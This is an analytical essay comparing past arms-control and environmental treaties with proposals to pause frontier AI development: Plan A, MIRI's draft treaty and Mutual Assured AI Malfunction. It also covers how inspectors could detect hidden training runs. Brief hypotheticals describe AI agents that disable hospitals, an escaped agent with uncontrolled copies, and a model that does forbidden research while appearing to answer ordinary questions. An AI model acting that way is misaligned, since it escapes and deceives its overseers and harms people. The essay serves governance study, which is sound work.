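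The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but American and Soviet testing continued underground for almost three more decades. Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs an aggressive underground programme in return for their support, and public pressure for a full ban weakened once testing moved underground. France and China never joined the treaty. China tested in the atmosphere until 1980 and France until 1974, stopping only after Australia and New Zealand had sued it at the International Court of Justice.

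### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and China's first test in 1964 made the danger more obvious. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had already tested a weapon could keep theirs but promised to pursue disarmament. Other members promised not to acquire any, and in return they could import civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

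The inspections work a little like a financial audit. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 542 kg, 8 kg is missing, roughly what the IAEA assumes a country needs for one bomb. But a measurement error of 1% would be 5.5 kg, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

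An audit of declared material can't find a site that the government never declared. Iraq had accepted IAEA inspections for years before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, inspectors found nuclear activities at 30 Iraqi sites, only one of which Iraq had declared, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. The IAEA already had the legal right to look for undeclared material, but it had concentrated on the declared sites.

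Its members responded by confirming that right, and in 1997 they approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 countries with both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, and 47 with only a safeguards agreement.

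Better inspections don't force a government to comply. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's declaration did not match the evidence. North Korea refused access to two sites, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and also have nuclear weapons. After India's first test in 1974, a group of exporting countries restricted nuclear trade with countries that did not accept full inspections, but it exempted India in 2008.

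Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American promises to defend allies and the high cost of a bomb. But the treaty is under strain. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the treaty's members failed in May to agree on a joint statement, the third review in a row to end without one. The United States accused Iran of denying inspectors access, while Iran accused the United States and Israel of attacking it twice in eight months.

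### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. International talks were slower, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

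Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The ozone hole alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet proved what caused it, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that it did not determine the outcome of the negotiations.

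The United States also had a strong reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring Americans more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country made cuts. A company in Gan's model of the AI race has much less reason to slow down alone.

Two other measures persuaded more countries to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993, and they planned to restrict products that contained CFCs. A country that exported refrigerators could therefore lose customers by staying out. The trade measures didn't satisfy China and India, which used few CFCs per person and objected to paying for damage that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs and gave them ten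 more years than rich countries to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Substitutes made it cheaper to limit CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years but came out in favour of international limits in 1986. It could expect to sell the replacements, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting it with CFCs. Many uses still had no good substitute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, but the limits gave companies a reason to develop them. One group of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and the protocol's members agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

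Governments report their own production and trade under the Montreal Protocol, and no inspectors visit factories. Scientists can check the totals by measuring the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and the emissions fell.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and countries have stopped using about 99% of the chemicals it was meant to eliminate. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

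### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a disaster to prompt them. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, after advisers told him that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from it. Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which looked harder to ban. Governments finished the convention in about three years, and it opened for signature in 1972.

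Countries agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention quickly, partly because it left out inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not inspect the site, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

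Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheaters and would expose biotechnology companies' secrets.

Negotiators began talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1968 and took about 24 years to reach agreement. Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, including a 1988 attack that killed thousands of Kurds in the town of Halabja, made a ban more urgent. The end of the Cold War made inspections acceptable to Moscow.

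Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their weapons, their weapons factories and many ordinary chemical plants, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects them. To protect trade secrets, a plant may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts 97 declared weapons factories, most of which have been verifiably destroyed. The United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile by July 2023. Countries outside the convention, such as Egypt, Israel and North Korea, can't buy certain chemicals from members.

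A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that none has ever taken place. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, then hid part of its stockpile and went on using chemical weapons. In 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, Britain blamed it for the nerve-agent poisoning of a former Russian spy in England.

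Inspections are probably one reason the chemical weapons treaty has worked better than the biological one, but comparing the two is not a fair test of inspections, because inspectors would have much less to find under the biological treaty. An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon and large plants to make it, while a small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen from a single vial.

### Bhopal

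On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous gas. The gas killed thousands of people within days and injured hundreds of thousands. The factory belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide.

No international limits followed, either on the chemical or on such factories. India and the United States passed new laws in 1986, and chemical companies promoted a voluntary safety programme. A 1993 International Labour Organization convention sets out what governments should do to prevent major industrial accidents, but only about 20 countries have ratified it.

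The Bhopal gas leak did not lead to international limits on methyl isocyanate, even though chemists already knew how to make the same pesticide without it. The likely reason is that the gas stayed in one city. Each government could protect its own people by regulating its own factories, whereas no country could keep out fallout or repair the ozone layer alone. A terrible AI accident within one country might likewise lead only to national laws.

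| Case | What prompted it | Time to agreement | How others check compliance | What happened to outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Atomic bombings, 1945 | Never agreed | An international body would have controlled dangerous plants | No agreement to join | Nuclear arms race |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Castle Bravo fallout, 1954 | 9 years | Their own instruments | France and China kept testing | Much less fallout, but testing moved underground |
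| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fear of many nuclear-armed countries | 10 years from Ireland's proposal | IAEA inspections | Limits on nuclear trade, later lifted for India | Nine nuclear-armed countries |
| Montreal Protocol | CFC research, 1974, and the ozone hole, 1985 | 13 years from the research, 2 from the hole | National reports and measurements of the air | Trade bans until they joined | About 99% of the chemicals gone |
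| Biological Weapons Convention | No single disaster | About 3 years | No inspections | No set penalty | Large secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Long talks, then Iraq's gas attacks | About 24 years | Inspections | Limits on trade in some chemicals | All declared stockpiles destroyed, with some cheating |
| Bhopal | Gas leak, 1984 | No comparable agreement | National authorities only | No agreement to join | New national laws |

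### Do disasters produce treaties?

The cases give only limited support to the idea that disasters lead to international limits. Castle Bravo led to a treaty, but only nine years later, after a separate crisis over Cuba. The bombing of Hiroshima did far more harm than Castle Bravo, yet the Baruch Plan failed. Countries agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention without a disaster to prompt them.

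Looking only at successful treaties makes disasters seem more likely to lead to treaties than they are. Suppose there were five treaties, four of which followed a disaster, but the world had 100 comparable disasters over the same period. Then only 4% of disasters led to a treaty. Predicting what will happen after the next AI accident requires knowing the share of disasters that lead to treaties, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

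Writers on AI governance tend to pick the strongest regimes as models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the nuclear and chemical inspection systems as the best precedents for binding AI rules. These systems are sensible sources of working methods, but they offer little evidence of how often governments manage to create such systems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found only two major non-nuclear arms agreements with verification requirements since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has since collapsed.

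The seven cases in the table are not a random sample either. They are famous, and most concern weapons that governments owned or wanted to own, whereas private companies build frontier AI.

### What lasting agreements have in common

Powerful countries have generally kept agreements that they thought served their own interests. The test ban left them free to test underground, and the NPT let five of them keep their nuclear weapons. The United States gained more from the Montreal Protocol than it paid. Limits on AI would serve such countries' interests only for some dangers. The United States and China would both like to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but each thinks that limiting its own developers would help the other. The Joint Chiefs made much the same argument in 1954.

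Governments also need a way to detect cheating. With earlier technologies, they could measure fallout and CFCs from abroad, and they could weigh plutonium. AI can be partly monitored too, because intelligence agencies probably know where most of the large data centres are. But satellites can't show whether the chips inside are training a more dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so researchers have proposed inspections. Once training has finished, the weights fit on a few storage drives, so a stolen copy is harder to police than training, much as a vial of anthrax is harder to police than a chemical weapons factory.

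Members of the Montreal Protocol, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention had something outsiders wanted, such as a market or reactor technology. For AI, the equivalent is advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons, and China cannot get those restrictions lifted by accepting safety rules. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans worked better as an incentive because any country could escape them by joining.

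Refrigerators work just as well without CFCs, but AI has no comparably good substitute. Much of what customers want from a frontier model, such as skill at finding software flaws, also makes it dangerous. Narrower models might replace general ones for some jobs, such as reading medical scans. Countries reached nuclear treaties without substitutes, so an agreement on AI does not require them, but they would make a limit much easier to accept.

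Two of the longest-lasting regimes have also changed their rules as they learned more. The IAEA's members strengthened its inspections after Iraq, and the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that binds everyone without ratification by each parliament. An AI agreement would need to move even faster. Epoch AI estimated in May that open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a limit that took nine years to negotiate would probably cover models that anyone could already download.

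## Agreeing to slow or halt AI development after a failure

Suppose an American developer's AI agents disable hospitals in several countries, and the presidents of the United States and China want everyone to stop training stronger models until researchers understand why the agents did it. The two governments would have to agree on what triggers the limits, what they cover, who checks compliance, what happens to violators and when the limits end. They would have little time to negotiate during a crisis, so researchers have started drafting possible terms in advance.

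### Three designs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a conditional slowdown called Plan A, summarised in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at audited sites.

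Plan A's trigger is a level of AI ability, but governments could use a failure instead. For example, a pause might begin if a developer could not confirm within 48 hours that it had shut down every copy of an escaped agent. The leading country would lose the most from a pause, so it would have a reason to hide its accidents, while the country behind would have a reason to exaggerate the leader's accidents. Both would gain less from hiding or exaggerating accidents if the automatic pause lasted only 30 days and could continue only if both governments agreed.

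The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would impose a halt as soon as it took effect, without waiting for a trigger. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI began turning from technical research towards policy in 2023, and it fears that developers will build advanced AI before anyone can make it safe. MIRI argues against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control how people use it, which is harder than controlling training.

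The draft measures training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform:

- Below 10^22 operations, developers could train without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, they could not train at all, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would cover models of a size already common in 2025. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few hobbyists.

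MIRI's draft also bans research into better training methods and faster AI chips, because these would let developers build ever more capable models without exceeding the limit. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement by consensus. Violators would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber attacks or military strikes on their data centres.

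*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a way to restrain AI development without a treaty. It argues that powerful states can already disable a rival's AI project and would do so rather than let the rival dominate them or lose control of its AI. If every state expects this, the paper argues, none should try to build superintelligence alone. It calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

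Under MAIM, a state might begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

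| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | AI reaches the level of top human experts | The agreement takes effect | A state decides that a rival's project is too dangerous |
| What it limits | Training of stronger models | Training, unmonitored chips and some research | Attempts to dominate through superintelligence |
| Who checks | Inspectors | A joint technical body, and each country's intelligence agencies | Each country's spies, perhaps with inspectors |
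| What happens to a violator | In Gan's model, the other country resumes development | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Sabotage, then military strikes |
| How it ends | Planned restart in 2040 | Council members agree to relax it | No set end |

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and a treaty would both combine inspections with the threat of sabotage. MIRI's draft treaty relies on that threat if inspections fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage under MAIM to persuade states to accept inspections, so that rivals do not attack a data centre that only serves customers.

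### How large a hidden training run would be

Consider a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. Assume that it takes six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. This is about 40% of an H100's maximum of 9.89 × 10^14, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The developer would need:

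10^26 / (15.8 million × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 16,000 chips

An H100 uses 700 watts. Doubling this to 1.4 kilowatts per chip allows for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. At that rate, the whole site would use about 22 megawatts.

MIRI's draft cites an estimate that better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability threefold each year. A year later, a model of the same ability would therefore need about 5,300 chips. Newer chips shrink the site further. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200, from the generation after the H100, performs up to 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and uses about 1 kilowatt. With the same assumptions about efficiency and cooling, the requirements are:

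| When training begins | With H100s | With B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 16,000 chips, 22 megawatts | 7,000 chips, 14 megawatts |
| One year later | 5,300 chips, 7.4 megawatts | 2,300 chips, 4.7 megawatts |
| Two years later | 1,800 chips, 2.5 megawatts | 780 chips, 1.6 megawatts |

The table covers a single training run with no breakdowns and leaves out the experiments that developers do beforehand. It is also based on steady progress, but one discovery can deliver roughly two years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. Someone cheating on the agreement could also spread the training over a year and use half as many chips.

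MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. If so, they would find the 16,000-chip site but might miss the 5,300-chip one. MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations is much harder to police because, on the same assumptions, a developer could reach it in six months with about 160 H100s, which would need 0.2 megawatts of power and could fit in an ordinary office building.

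### Four ways to look for cheating

Chip records are the most obvious place to start, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. They would have more trouble tracking chips already sold. MIRI estimates that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would be enough for six of the 16,000-chip runs. In November, The Straits Times reported fresh scrutiny of alleged smuggling of Nvidia's best chips into China, which also makes some chips of its own.

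Smuggled chips still have to be housed in a data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centres contain many other specialised parts, so records from the suppliers of those parts could also reveal a hidden site.

Once inspectors know about a site, they can visit it and count the chips. MIRI's draft would give them access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. But each inspection needs the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

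Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. Inspectors could ask the operator to declare each job, then rerun a sample of the jobs to check that the results match. They could also connect the chips with slow cables to hinder training while still letting the chips answer customers' questions, since training currently requires much faster data exchange between chips. The slow cables would stop being effective if researchers learned to train well over slow connections. In the extreme case, a developer could avoid data centres by spreading training over thousands of consumer devices. A sufficiently capable model could also do forbidden AI research while appearing to answer ordinary questions.

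Power use can reveal an undeclared data centre, because satellites can detect waste heat and large transmission lines. However, satellites are little help in finding a site with only a few hundred chips. Someone could also hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so MIRI suggests inspecting aluminium smelters. Changes in a data centre's power use may also help inspectors distinguish training from serving customers.

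Whistleblowers can report a site of any size, and they may know its purpose. MIRI's draft would offer them and their families asylum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and thinks countries could set them up in under a year. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

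1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If only 20 people know, the chance that at least one of them speaks up falls to 18%. It also falls to 18% if 200 people know but fear reduces each one's chance of speaking up to 0.1%. Whistleblowers are therefore least useful against a small project in a country that punishes dissent severely.

Evading one of these checks may make a cheat easier to catch with another. Dividing 5,300 chips among ten buildings would make each building harder to see from space, but the project would need more staff, any of whom might reveal it.

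### How long a pause could last

Detecting a violation helps only if the other country still has time to respond. In Gan's example, one country is six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower continued, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would learn less from the leader as the gap narrowed.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project started later would advance faster. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Gan calculates that once this time falls below 6.9 months, deterring cheats costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. A pause could last longer or might not start at all, depending on its terms:

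| Change to the example | How long the pause can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do more safety research and can check that the other does too | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot begin |

Even the longest of these pauses is only about half as long as Plan A's five years. The exact dates deserve little weight because Gan assumed the values behind them, but the shrinking time to respond is a problem for any long pause. Limiting chip production would probably help, and MIRI's draft lets the Executive Council do this.

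The response time also shrinks if the countries are closer in computing power. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. American restrictions on chip sales therefore make a pause easier to enforce, but they also give China a reason to refuse one.

### Deciding when to stop

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how past treaties end, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None of these treaties set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. An AI agreement needs such conditions more than most, because its members would give up large benefits for as long as it lasted.

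A fixed end date for a halt is easy to check, but the danger might not have passed by then. Developers might also collect chips during the halt and prepare a huge training run for the day after it ends. An expert council could instead judge directly whether the danger has passed, but governments might reject its conclusions, and companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy the council's test without becoming safer.

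Finke recommends an agreement that begins with a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. This sensibly avoids asking negotiators to define "safe" during a crisis, but it leaves the hardest decision until later, when the countries may disagree about it more than they did at the start.

Countries will probably insist on a right to withdraw. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and would make a departing country hand over or disable its large groups of chips. That is much safer for everyone else, but a government angry enough to leave might refuse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions.

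### Would the United States and China agree?

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who founded the AI risk company Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and do not expect a treaty. Jeremie told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. But the brothers think an AI incident that killed many people could lead to an emergency deal between Trump and Xi. Their scenario is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million.

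A U.S. president can agree with other countries to slow or halt AI development without Senate approval, but a successor can abandon the deal. President Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and President Donald Trump withdrew from it three years later.

Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, also considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely. His view is compatible with the Harris brothers' view of an emergency deal, because he was discussing the talks before the Shenzhen summit and they are imagining talks after a catastrophe.

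Asia Society also doubts that the current talks will lead to a single arms control treaty. It says one practical obstacle is that neither government has a fully developed body for judging how dangerous a frontier model is. The American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete, and several Chinese ministries and agencies have a claim to the job. If each country's experts disagreed about whether a model had crossed a threshold, their presidents would have nobody with clear authority to settle the dispute.

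Some American analysts do not want a binding deal even if China would accept one. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports regular talks and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments because China might not reciprocate. The US government told the Security Council in September that it did not want a pause either.

MIRI concedes that the political will for its treaty does not exist, but argues that leaders would find it if they understood the danger. MIRI assumes that leaders who studied the evidence would agree with it, but many experts who have studied the evidence do not.

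Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* argues that shocking events, rather than years of debate, have often pushed governments to control new technologies. The history of earlier treaties only partly supports this. A disaster could also worsen relations between the US and China if each blamed the other. I think an emergency deal is more likely than a treaty, but only after an incident that both governments accept was an accident. The deal would probably cover only the largest training runs and last a few months.

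### Objections to a halt

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think the main problem is that China would cheat. They argue that American companies would mostly obey the limits because American courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a good reason to take this concern seriously.

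MIRI agrees that the United States and China would not trust each other, so its draft lets both run their own checks and gives them all the information the joint body collects. But it also allows lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres, where either government would probably cheat if it wanted to.

A halt would also delay any benefits more capable AI could bring, such as new medicines. MIRI argues that people could keep using current models and developing specialised ones, and that the remaining benefits do not justify even a 10% chance of human extinction. In a 2023 survey that MIRI cites, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most thought the chance was lower. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might still support a pause of a few months but reject a halt that could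 last for decades.

Critics also worry about who would hold power under such a treaty. The United States and China could amend MIRI's draft for every member without anyone else's consent, and governments would track the jobs of AI researchers and interview them about their work. MIRI replies that without a halt, as few as one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This reply is weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because people would then live with the surveillance for a long time to avoid a distant danger.

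The most serious objection is that enforcement could start a war. Members of MIRI's treaty would agree not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Hendrycks and his co-authors think bombing would probably be unnecessary because cyber attacks could be enough. They recommend building data centres away from cities and agreeing in advance on what each step of escalation means.

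*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that deterring rivals by threatening sabotage would stay safe. If AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Even before then, a country might mistake an ordinary bug in its training run for sabotage and retaliate against its rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to disguise an attack, but it could also lead to this kind of mistake.

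### What to prepare before a failure

Jeremie Harris says that the United States could not confidently check today whether China had stopped developing AI. If the two presidents agreed to a halt now, their intelligence agencies could watch the largest data centres from outside but could not tell what the chips were doing.

The countries could shut those data centres down completely, which inspectors and satellites could confirm much more easily. But this would cut off the hospitals, companies and government offices that use existing models, so both governments would soon be under pressure to end the shutdown. If they prepared in advance, they could agree to something less drastic.

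They would need to know where the chips are. MIRI's draft includes a timetable for finding them, starting with the largest groups:

| Group of H100s | Time needed to reach 10^24 operations | When authorities would register it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable roughly matches the time each group would need to break the limit, assuming the chips use less precise numbers and run about two and a half times as fast as in the example above. The timetable contradicts another part of the draft, which gives countries 120 days to find every group of more than 16. The first-day deadline is realistic only if authorities already know where the large sites are, so MIRI wants governments to start tracking them before any agreement.

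Chips that could securely report their own use would make inspections easier. MIRI cites an estimate that they would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. Without such chips, inspectors would need to be on site, which would require recruiting and training them beforehand.

Other preparations would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to a halt. MIRI suggests that they tell each other about large training runs in advance and exchange confidential lists of their data centres every year. They could also let each other's inspectors practise at one or two commercial sites, to test whether rerunning a sample of jobs detects a hidden training run. Each government could choose one body to assess dangerous models, and developers could keep records of past training for inspectors to compare with new activity.

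The two governments could also write most of the agreement now and leave the limits blank. In a crisis, the presidents would then have to settle only a few numbers and dates, while engineers began checks they had already tried.
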